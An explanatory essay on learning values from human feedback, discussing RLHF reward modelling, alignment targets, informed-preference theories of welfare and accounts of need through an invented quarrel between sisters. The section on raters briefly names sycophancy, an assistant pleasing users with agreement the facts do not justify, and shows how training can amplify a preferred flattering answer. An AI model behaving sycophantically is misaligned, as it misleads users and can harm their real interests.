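# Distinguishing human interests from unhealthy preferences when learning values from human feedback

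## What a human comparison records, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write down in advance what a good result looks like, as with a helpful answer to a personal question. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the system to produce more answers like the ones people pick. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were both trained with this method.

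Learning from human comparisons works well to the extent that people pick what is good for them. They often do, but sometimes they pick what flatters them or what they will regret, and training treats those choices the same way. It is hard to tell these choices from the good ones, and to say by whose standard a choice counts as bad.

### From a choice to a score

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown by what they choose or say. A comparison is a recorded judgement that one of two AI answers is better, and the rater is the paid worker or user who makes it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how comparisons shape a chat assistant in three steps.

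1. Developers take a language model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions reliably.
2. They collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of that language model with its output replaced by a single number. The number is a score for the answer.
3. The assistant generates answers to a large stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

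In the third step, the score replaces the rater, who no longer needs to read the answers. Anything the comparisons didn't record is therefore missing from then on.

In an invented case, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister describes the quarrel to a chat assistant and asks whether she was in the wrong. In answer A, the assistant says she was right. In answer B, it sympathises and asks how her sister might see it. Offered this pair many times, she chooses A 80% of the time.

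To turn that 80% into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden strength, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, then

log [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their scores. Her odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so A scores about 1.39 higher than B.

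In practice the reward model reaches this gap by trial and correction. For each comparison it incurs a penalty of −log σ(d), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) converts that difference into a probability. With A chosen four times in five, a gap of zero between A and B costs 0.69 per comparison on average. A gap of 1.39 costs 0.50, which is the minimum. A gap of 3 costs 0.65, because the occasions when she chose B then count heavily against it. (A real dataset would seldom contain the same pair many times over. The reward model pools comparisons from many raters and many questions, and learns which features of an answer tend to win.)

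The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out for the formula in general, adding 100 to both changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and no score on it means that an answer is good or bad for her. Both answers might be excellent, or both might be harmful, with A less unpleasant to read.

The last training step can also magnify the gap. Developers usually penalize drift from the starting model, and the outcome depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and the starting model gave each half the time. With perfect optimization, the trained model would then give A with odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1, that reproduces her 80%. At β = 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, and at β = 0.1 they exceed a million to one, so she would almost always get A.

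The record leaves out a lot. Some interfaces let raters mark how much better one answer is on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The record also leaves out her reasons. She may choose A because her sister really did behave badly, because A is soothing, or because she has already spent a week considering her sister's side and is tired of it. The record is the same in each case. It also doesn't show that she chose while she was still angry, and it includes nothing that happens between the sisters a month later.

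*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how RLHF inherited its premises from economics and control theory, including the assumptions that all preferences can be quantified and that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. The paper treats a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values. That caution seems right, and it applies even more to interests, which raters are usually not asked about.

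### Who makes the comparisons

In the sister case the rater and the user are the same person, but often they are different people. Developers buy comparisons from data companies, whose workers follow long written instructions about what to prefer. Lambert lists as an open question whether these workers apply the instructions or their own values. He also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should be the one who judges the answers, a question he traces to the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, which means pleasing the user with agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. A stranger has no stake in hearing that the woman was right, but also knows nothing about her sister and does not have to live with the effects of the answer.

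Users also supply judgements. Chat products sometimes show two answers side by side, and many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these signals, while others use them only to evaluate models. Company disclosures confirm that human judgements are still used but give little detail. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in the later stages of training and includes user interactions among the sources of training data. Google (2026) lists human-preference data again in a July training summary for Gemini. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning, which could include judgements by both people and machines.

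AI models now make a large share of these comparisons. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a method from 2022, popularised the practice. The developer writes a list of principles. A language model receives a question, two answers and a principle from the list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developer then trains a reward model on these picks, just as with human ones. A newer variant gives the AI judge a rubric, which is a checklist written for that question. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI data as the reverse. AI judges are consistent, so their mistakes all go in the same direction. He adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much of each kind of data went into the latest models.

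Written principles have become more important since then. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its counterpart, the Model Spec, as a target to train towards and evaluate against, and commits to optimising answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

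What an AI judge's comparison records depends on the principle the judge is given. To take two invented examples, it may well pick A if the principle is "prefer the answer that respects the user's own view of her life", but it will probably pick B if the principle is "prefer the answer that protects her close relationships". A developer who writes principles can therefore put a view about users' interests directly into the training data instead of hoping that clicks will reveal it, although that view is the developer's own.

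### Welfare, interests and needs

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. An interest is whatever makes that life go better, whether or not the person prefers it. A need is a narrower kind of interest, something a person must have to avoid harm or reach a minimum level of welfare. The woman in the example hardly needs to be told she was right, but she may need some company and support over the years, and she may get it from her sister.

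Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, are good for a person even if the person neither wants nor enjoys them.

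These theories can disagree about the quarrel. For a hedonist, A is better if the relief it brings outweighs any later loneliness. On a desire theory, the answer depends largely on which desire counts, since she wants to hear that she was right and presumably also wants a sister she can talk to. An objective list that includes close relationships favours B if B helps to mend this one, but whether it does is a factual question outside any theory of welfare.

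Economists have long used the satisfaction of preferences to measure welfare. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces how this practice passed into AI training, drawing on a critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. RLHF requires only that getting what you prefer is usually evidence of being better off, which is a weaker claim than that being better off consists in getting what you prefer. The weaker claim can be true in general and still fail for a particular kind of choice. An "unhealthy preference" is one whose satisfaction harms its holder's own interests, and the dispute is over what makes a preference unhealthy.

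### Six things an AI system could align with

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, at the AI company DeepMind, gave the most widely used classification of the options in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguishes six targets that people conflate when they talk of aligning AI with "what humans want". The right-hand column applies them to the invented case.

| Target | What the AI system does | In the quarrel |
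|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally says | Answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether she was in the wrong |
| Intentions | What the user means | Helps with whatever she was after, perhaps deciding whether to ring her sister |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows she prefers | Gives answer A |
| Ideal preferences | What she would want if she were informed and rational | Gives the answer she would pick if she knew, for instance, what her sister was thinking |
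| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Gives whichever answer makes her life go better |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | Also weighs what is fair to the sister |

Gabriel moves down the list by finding fault with each target in turn. Literal obedience gives people what they asked for in the way King Midas got it. Intentions are better, but a person can intend something foolish or misinformed. Against revealed preferences, the target closest to ordinary RLHF, he has several complaints. Behaviour is consistent with many different underlying goals, so anyone who infers goals from it must assume something contestable about how rational people are. People also have preferences for things that harm them, because they lack information, are addicted, care far too little about later consequences, or want to hurt themselves. And they adapt: someone with few opportunities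 may learn to want little. (He also mentions preferences about how other people should live, and malicious ones. Those raise the separate question of harm to others.)

Ideal preferences are free of mistakes that come from ignorance and bad reasoning. Gabriel doubts that this is enough, since on David Hume's view of reason a perfectly informed and consistent person could still aim at their own ruin. A richer notion of rationality might rule out such aims, for example by treating a life spent counting blades of grass at the cost of health and friends as irrational. But philosophers disagree about whether ends can be rational or irrational at all, and about which ends would be rational.

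Interests therefore appeal to him, partly because people disagree less about them. He thinks most people accept a core of human well-being, which includes physical health and security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Nobody can observe an interest directly, but researchers can gather data on what makes lives go well. An AI system that served interests would not help its user with self-harm, and if it had many users, it would be less likely to harm anyone. He concludes that AI should not act against human interests, and treats this as a rough boundary on acceptable use.

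Gabriel's objections to using interests as the target are moral. Stealing might be in a person's interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat might benefit a society, but both would still be wrong. An account of interests also does not explain how to trade one person's interests against another's, or whether future people and animals count, and it may leave out things like the value of the natural world. Gabriel therefore prefers values as the target, in the form of principles that could combine a user's direction with objective limits.

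These objections mostly concern what is owed to others, so they matter little for the narrower question of what is good for the person giving feedback. The problem for that question is the earlier claim that disagreement about well-being is narrow. People may largely agree on which goods belong on the list, but even those who agree on every item can rank two answers differently, and a reward model has to rank them. In the case of the woman and her sister, answer A supports her sense of self-worth and answer B supports a close relationship, and both goods are on the list. Autonomy is also on it, and she has chosen A four times out of five.

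To align AI with people's interests, a developer has to answer three easily confused questions: what an interest is, whether feedback can reveal it, and who may decide when the user and the developer disagree. Answering one does not settle the others. Even if hedonism were true and everyone knew it, her 80% would not show which answer brings her more happiness over the next year. And even if a developer could measure that happiness exactly and found that B brought her more, it would remain debatable whether the developer may give her B when she keeps asking for A.

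A fair procedure doesn't settle what an interest is either. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements. This kind of survey helps with the complaint that one company is deciding for everyone. But it collects more preferences, this time about how models should treat people in general, and those can be mistaken in the same ways as one person's choices between answers. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will not solve this problem, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs between values to make. Until someone defines what makes an answer good for a person, nobody can check whether that person's choices are evidence of it.

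## Interests as the preferences of a better-informed self

One way to define what makes an answer good for a person is to start from her preferences and correct the mistakes in them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) motivates this approach with the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. The two are incompatible, so the marriage would be unhappy and would not benefit her. If she knew this, she would presumably want something else, and that new preference seems a better guide to her good.

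Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds two intuitions behind accounts of this kind. The first is that a person's good should depend on something in her, since otherwise it is hard to see why she should care about it. The second is that she can be wrong about her good because she can be wrong about the facts. These accounts are also attractive to a developer training a reward model, because they could let the developer correct raters' choices without importing the developer's own idea of a good life.

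### What counts as a correction

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by repeatedly and vividly exposing the person who has it to all the available facts that bear on it, without persuasion or reward. Brandt considered the desire rational if it survived. For example, a man might avoid dogs because one bit him when he was four. If enough accurate information about dogs would remove the aversion, it fails the test.

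The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy and malice, but that exclusion protects other people and doesn't bear on what is good for the person who has the preference. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) sets a less demanding standard, under which a desire is informed if a person forms it when she properly appreciates what the thing she wants is like.

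Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes "ideal" preferences from less demanding "informed" preferences. Ideal preferences are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. Informed preferences require only accurate information about the options and considered judgement, and they may be partly inconsistent. Fumagalli gives up the ideal version and defends the informed one.

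### Lonnie and the glass of milk

The philosopher Peter Railton worked out the ideal version in most detail. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, psychology, history and circumstances, along with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Railton calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition.

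Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is also dehydrated, but he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluid would soon help, even with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows all this and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus would still want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place, so drinking them is in Lonnie's interest even though he wants milk.

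Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two selves have different interests. In Railton's example, A+ wants no more information for himself because he already has all of it, but he could well want the ignorant A to seek some. The same is true of the woman who quarrelled with her sister. Her fully informed self already knows how her sister sees the quarrel and has no use for answer B, which asks about it, but may well want B for the actual woman, who is angry and doesn't know. Fumagalli notes that even Sobel, a leading critic of these accounts, grants that Railton's formula avoids confusing the two selves' interests.

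On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids, but that wish is not what makes them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist would give a certain event a probability of one fifth because the physics makes its chance one fifth, and the physicist's opinion has no effect on the uranium. Interests can therefore be investigated without consulting Lonnie-Plus. For example, a doctor could use a blood test to find out what is good for Lonnie.

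The doctor can stand in for Lonnie's better-informed self because almost any version of Lonnie would want to stop feeling ill. The quarrel is harder because a full list of the facts, including the woman's pride, her affection for her sister and how she would feel after an awkward phone call, doesn't determine how much each should weigh. On Railton's account, the weights depend on what her informed self would want, so the imaginary advisor is still needed here.

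Railton also describes how people come to want what is good for them without an ideal advisor. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys several bottles because the taste reminds him of home, and wakes up feeling better. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why they work. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. He uses it to make some cautious predictions, including that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works.

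These predictions are a reason to have the user, rather than a paid stranger, compare AI answers, but only if the user has had a chance to learn. Lonnie learned because he drank first and felt the result within hours. Someone who picks the more soothing of two answers usually does so before either has had any consequences, and if a friendship cools over the next year, she may never connect it with the advice. Railton doesn't claim the mechanism is reliable. He thinks people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

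### Can one self compare two lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the fully informed advisor is unworkable. The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. To say which of two lives is better for a person, the advisor has to know what each is like. Descriptions are not enough, because some knowledge comes only from experience. So the advisor has to live both lives, and there are two ways to do that.

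On the serial model, the advisor lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all. But memories of earlier lives change the experience of later ones. Someone who remembers fifty cities cannot find out what it is like to spend a contented life in one village, knowing nothing else. On the amnesia model, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, and so experiences each as its owner would. The advisor may then reach conflicting verdicts in different lives, and it is unclear what could settle the conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes the underlying thought that the limits the theory removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

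Connie Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) examines "Ideal Advisor" views and reaches a similar conclusion by considering character. In a review of the paper, Kurt Norlin (1995) writes that choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves a person's tastes as they were, whereas choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that it would have no personality left with which to prefer one.

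The usual reply is that Sobel and Rosati ask for too much. Gwern says their argument assumes that the advisor must never err, and he rejects this assumption because every method of ethical judgement would fail that standard. He also reports two replies from graduate theses. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being precise, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to take up the viewpoint of a life, because knowing what something is like is different from evaluating it. It also may not matter if some lives can't be ranked. Railton allows for several options that are equally best for a person, which he thinks makes the notion of a person's good pluralistic and not defective.

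These replies seem adequate for most of what a chat assistant does. The woman's informed self only has to compare a month of silence with her sister to a month that starts with a difficult conversation, rather than a village life to fifty cities, and she has probably been through both kinds of month before. Sobel's argument is stronger when the question is whether to leave a religion or have a child, and perhaps also when thousands of small answers gradually change what a person is able to care about.

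### Why listen to the improved self?

Even if the advisor is possible, its wishes may carry no authority. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In Rosati's example, as Norlin summarizes it, a woman bluntly tells her friends their faults and has no feeling for how this hurts them. To understand her situation fully, her advisor must feel the friends' discomfort, and it then wants her to be gentler. But the woman lacks the empathy that produced this wish, so it may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate-lover's cravings would move someone who hates chocolate. Loeb similarly objects that the informed counterpart would differ so much from the person that its motives hardly seem relevant to her good.

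Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motives include her ideals about what sort of person to be. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder than she is, the advisor's wish is not foreign to her. Railton answers that, as a matter of psychology, someone who doubts whether a thing is good for her, and learns that she would not want herself to want it if she knew everything, will normally count that against it. He admits that reason and logic may not require her to. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to an advisor who knows everything about the options. He suggests that Rosati might accept the account if "full information" meant only what the person herself is capable of knowing.

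Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches a limit of this kind from within Railton's formula. The informed self can't want the actual self to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and whether it would be irrational depends on how she could acquire it. So what the informed self wants for her depends on what it could reliably convey to her. Lonnie-Plus may want Lonnie to drink water, but it is harder to see how he could want Lonnie to desire water while Lonnie still believes he needs milk.

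Another worry is that so much information would harm the advisor. Sobel suggests that it might go mad, or feel such contempt for our limited lives that it would wish us dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, which is fair if the advisor is an abstract procedure, but a procedure with no human reactions also strengthens Rosati's complaint. A milder version of the worry is harder to dismiss, because someone who vividly imagined every way surgery can go wrong might refuse an operation she needs without having learned anything false. Railton concedes that giving people the necessary information may disturb the interests being measured. He replies that asking people about their ordinary preferences disturbs those too, and that the remedy is caution and a theory of how the disturbance works.

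All this favours the modest version that Griffin and Fumagalli defend, but that version requires someone to say how much information is enough. Fumagalli accepts that the standard may vary with the person and the choice. In the quarrel, one could tell the woman what her sister was thinking, show her figures on how often such rifts become permanent, or play her a recording of an old woman who regrets one. All three would be accurate, but each might lead her to a different choice. Railton hopes that small changes in belief add up to a definite ideal preference, but this depends on the order of the changes not mattering in the end, which he calls a "big if".

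The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who bases a person's good on her attitudes should correct those attitudes at all. In an analogy quoted by a reader of Gwern's essay, he says it makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the watch tracks a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to check. Similarly, if preferring something makes it good, an uninformed preference should do as well as an informed one. Sobel (2009) replies that the attitude has to be towards the thing itself, and a man who refuses pineapple without ever having tasted it is rejecting something he only imagines. This justifies giving people a true picture of their options, but it less clearly justifies removing impatience or weak will, since an impatient person may see the options perfectly well.

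### True preferences beneath mistakes

Many behavioural economists reached a similar view through experiments. When small changes in presentation alter what people choose, they conclude that people have a stable underlying preference and that some of the choices are mistakes. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to steer people towards options that would make them better off by their own judgement. Their benchmark is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover such choices "preference purification".

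*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a numerical method for correcting preferences, proposed by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about health risks, and some of the answers conflict. The doctor estimates from those answers how far the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, resets both to the values that standard decision theory treats as unbiased, and chooses by the corrected preferences. A developer with a trustworthy list of human biases could try something similar on comparisons of AI answers.

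Infante and colleagues accept this approach when something outside the person determines the right answer. Energy suppliers sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, so a customer who picks a more expensive one has made a mistake. But many of the famous cases lack such an outside standard. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had first received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. In another experiment, more workers picked an unhealthy snack for delivery a week later if they chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier. Their hunger is no reason to want a Mars bar next week, but it doesn't follow that they truly want an apple instead.

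Infante and colleagues test the idea of a hidden preference by imagining Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but perfect memory, intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, yet he may still find that this knowledge doesn't make either option better overall. He also feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by following it. So even a perfected Joe may have no stable preference, and economists who assume one are imagining a rational agent inside Joe whose preferences are distorted by faulty psychology.

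Fumagalli answers that a welfare measure needs no such inner agent. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose one person gave both mug prices. Whatever the wording, she would choose the mug over $2 and $8 over the mug, so those rankings stand. At $5 her choice depends on the wording, and the method gives no ranking unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Fumagalli thinks the range of prices left unranked is often narrow enough for the method to be useful.

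This seems right, but it helps little with the quarrel. The woman chose A 80% of the time and B the rest, so neither is unambiguously better. Suppose that she chose A whenever she was angry and B on calmer days. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst set aside choices that people make while something impairs their attention or their ability to process information. If anger does that, only the choices of B remain. But anger might instead help her see her sister's behaviour clearly, in which case the calm choices are suspect. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has raised the general problem that when a person's preferences are inconsistent, something has to determine which of them count towards welfare. The woman's choices can't do so here, because the dispute is about which of them to count.

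Perhaps neither choice is a mistake. An essay on the LSE blog site argues that desires for things like health and tastiness are vague and that there may be several permissible ways to trade them off, so a person can choose differently on different days without error. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, calls it an error to blame individuals for such inconsistency. In work on AI alignment, *Consistencies as meta-preferences* considers someone who wants a certain amount of company in an average week, and so seeks people out on some days and avoids them on others. An AI system could treat that as bias and delete one of the two wishes, or it could treat the weekly average as what the person really wants. A reward model that gave A and B equal scores would still be making an assumption, because it would treat them as equally good for her, and her record doesn't show that either.

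### Extrapolating everyone at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a version for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His proposal was roughly that a very powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree and hold back where they don't. Gwern thinks the idea is close enough to Brandt's and Railton's that Sobel's criticism may apply to it too. A reader of the essay points out that Yudkowsky consults improved selves about what to value in general, whereas Railton uses them to define how well one person's life goes.

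The main objection is that the extrapolated wishes may not converge. Railton gives some hope of agreement on basic goods, since people with similar bodies and circumstances should have similar interests, but he expects no single kind of life to suit everyone. If the wishes agree only on food, safety and company, the AI has little guidance in the cases that people argue about. The outcome may also depend on how designers set up the extrapolation. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several candidates, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, a long process of reflection, negotiation between perspectives and the removal of biases. These could produce different results, and asking an improved humanity to choose among them would first require a way to improve it.

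### Someone who knows and still wants it

Suppose a lung specialist smokes thirty cigarettes a day. He knows the figures, has watched patients die, and has thought about it calmly on many evenings. He would rather smoke and die at sixty-five than stop. Defenders of informed preferences can first look for something he has missed. Perhaps he has never known what three months without nicotine would feel like, or his calm evenings all came just after a cigarette. They might also ask which preferences he would like to have, although he may be content with the ones he has. In many real cases they will find something, and an AI system that only supplied the missing facts would already be better than one that gave people what they asked for.

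If the search finds nothing, these accounts imply that smoking is good for him on balance. Railton distinguishes "a good" for a person from "the good" for that person, so health can still be a good for the specialist even if something else outweighs it. But Railton accepts the conclusion about what is good on balance. He writes that some people may be put together so that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing, and he thinks it wishful to deny this. People who find a desire repulsive can still call it morally or aesthetically bad, but that is different from calling it bad for the person who has it.

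One could insist that a fully informed specialist would also know that an early death is bad for him. That would preserve the verdict by counting the true theory of welfare among the facts, but his informed preference would then follow from a standard of welfare that the account was supposed to provide. The philosopher Alexander Sarch, quoted by Fumagalli, complains that this leaves the account unilluminating. Hausman concludes more generally that finding out what people would prefer with good information is different from finding out what is good for them.

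So the approach can identify a preference as unhealthy when it depends on a mistake, as Lonnie's wish for milk does. But Lonnie's case is unusually easy because his interest is also a need. Railton remarks that we might classify the interests in his early examples as needs, and a dehydrated person needs fluid whether or not any version of that person would ask for it. Anyone who thinks the specialist is harming himself, despite all he knows, has to appeal to something like a need, which doesn't depend on what any version of him would want.

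## Needs as a separate basis for interests

A child who gets too little vitamin D can develop rickets, so children needed the vitamin long before anyone discovered it. But a person can't want something she has no idea of, and whether she wants it also depends on how she thinks of it. A woman who doesn't know that her new neighbour is a doctor may want to see a doctor without wanting to see her neighbour. But if she needs a doctor and he is the only one in town, she needs to see her neighbour, whatever she believes about him.

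McLeod (2011) argues in *Knowledge of Need* that people don't feel their needs. Someone who feels thirsty usually needs water, but some medicines cause thirst in people who have drunk plenty, and a patient with a stomach injury may feel thirsty when drinking would hurt him. People infer what they need from signs, as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, although habit can make the inference so quick that they don't notice it. A rater's choice may be one of these signs. When the woman who quarrelled with her sister picks the answer that takes her side, someone might infer that she needs reassurance, company, or a night's sleep. That inference relies on knowledge about people beyond what her choice shows.

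People can't give up their needs either. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, point out that hunger strikers can refuse food but can't stop needing it. Likewise, someone who has learned to want very little still needs as much as before. The lung specialist knows everything about smoking and still prefers to smoke, but he would need working lungs whatever he preferred.

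### Does every need serve a further purpose?

An arsonist needs matches to start a fire. This is an instrumental need, meaning something required for a goal, whatever the goal is worth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes, it gives nobody a reason to hand him the matches. The child's need for vitamin D is a categorical need, because she comes to harm without it. (Other writers call such needs absolute, fundamental or welfare needs.)

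The political philosopher Brian Barry doubted that this distinction is useful. In *Political Argument* (1965), he held that it always makes sense to ask what a thing is needed for, and that what matters is the end it serves. If Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, the reason to give her one is to prevent sunburn. Barry accepted that people who talk about a person's needs usually have a narrow range of ends in mind, such as health, but he still thought the only interesting questions were about the ends. If Barry is right, a developer who sets out to serve users' needs must still choose which ends to serve, and the developer's own ideals could influence that choice.

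David Wiggins, whose essay *Claims of Need* (1987) shaped most later work on the subject, replied that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, the purpose could be almost anything, so the speaker has to supply it. In the categorical sense, the purpose is to avoid harm, and this is part of the word's meaning. When a parent says that the baby needs a clean nappy, it would be bizarre to ask "What for?", because anyone familiar with babies and nappies already knows the answer.

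McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, gives a different reply that doesn't depend on what the word "need" means. He asks what Barry's side means by an "end". If an end is something a being with a mind aims at, plants have no needs of their own, and a tree in a world without minds wouldn't need water. McLeod finds this implausible. If an end can be any outcome, such as the tree's survival, everyone can agree that the tree needs water for something. But then the need doesn't depend on anybody's goals, which is all that defenders of categorical needs were claiming.

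Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, disagrees with both Barry and Wiggins about what "need" means. He thinks the word works like "must" and always means that some standard requires a thing. The standard may be the rules of an election, the laws of nature, morality or a person's own good, and the context usually shows which one the speaker means. On this view, the arsonist's need for matches and the baby's need for a clean nappy differ in the standard that applies.

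The dispute over the word "need" matters little for judging preferences. Even if every need serves an end, the lung specialist can't drop the end of avoiding harm by ceasing to care about it. But Barry's objection does mean that anyone who appeals to needs has to explain what harm is, and how closely something must be connected with avoiding harm to count as a need.

### Two tests for a need

Wiggins spelled out the connection in terms of possible futures. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, pieces his analysis together from several passages, and it comes to this:

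*A person needs to have x at time t₁ if and only if there is some time t₂ such that every realistic future in which she is unharmed at t₂ is one in which she has x at t₁, and there is at least one such future.*

Put simply, a person needs something if she has it in every realistic future where she is unharmed. A realistic future has the same past and laws of nature as the actual world, is economically, technologically and politically conceivable, and does not depend on unacceptable conduct. For instance, a barefoot man needs money for shoes partly because futures where he steals them don't count as realistic.

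It is hard for any particular thing to pass this test. The woman needs answer B, which asks how her sister might see the quarrel, only if she gets B in every realistic future where she comes to no harm. She doesn't, because her sister might ring first. Colton makes the same objection with a man who wakes up stranded in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night ahead. He would naturally say that he needs a large campfire, that he needs warm clothes, and that he needs a dune buggy to drive him to safety. But he survives without a fire in some futures, without warm clothes in others, and without a buggy in others. On Wiggins's analysis, all he needs is something that will keep him warm or take him to safety.

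Wiggins's analysis also implies that people have needs they don't in fact have. For example, a man has a dental appointment tomorrow that will be painful but will prevent worse trouble later. He will get through tomorrow unharmed only if he skips it. The analysis requires only that there be *some* time at which the person is unharmed only if he has the thing, so it implies that the man needs to skip the dentist. It also counts necessary truths as needs. Every animal born a thousand years from now will be identical with itself in every possible future, including all those in which the man is unharmed, so the analysis implies that he needs this too. Colton objects to this result less because it is odd than because the man would gain nothing from having the need met.

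Colton therefore compares life with the thing to life without it. A person needs something if and only if, without it, her life from now on

- would for some stretch of time be unsatisfactory, and worse on average than with it, and
- would be worse in total than with it.

To apply this to the dentist case with invented numbers, suppose each of the next six days has a value from 0 to 10, with 6 as the lowest satisfactory value. If the man attends, tomorrow is worth 4 and the other five days are worth 7 each, for a total of 39. If he skips, tomorrow is worth 7, but toothache reduces the other five days to 2 each, for a total of 17. Attending makes tomorrow unsatisfactory but gives the higher total, so he doesn't need to skip. He does need to attend, because skipping would make five days unsatisfactory and lower the total.

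The account now also gives the right answer in the desert case. Nothing else is on its way, so the man would be much worse off without the campfire, and the same is true of the clothes and the buggy. A bad stretch can be short, so someone with an hour's headache coming on needs a painkiller even if the rest of her life will go well. But a comfortable air traveller who accepts a wad of cash to take a later flight didn't need to refuse it, because the money makes up for a tedious afternoon at the airport.

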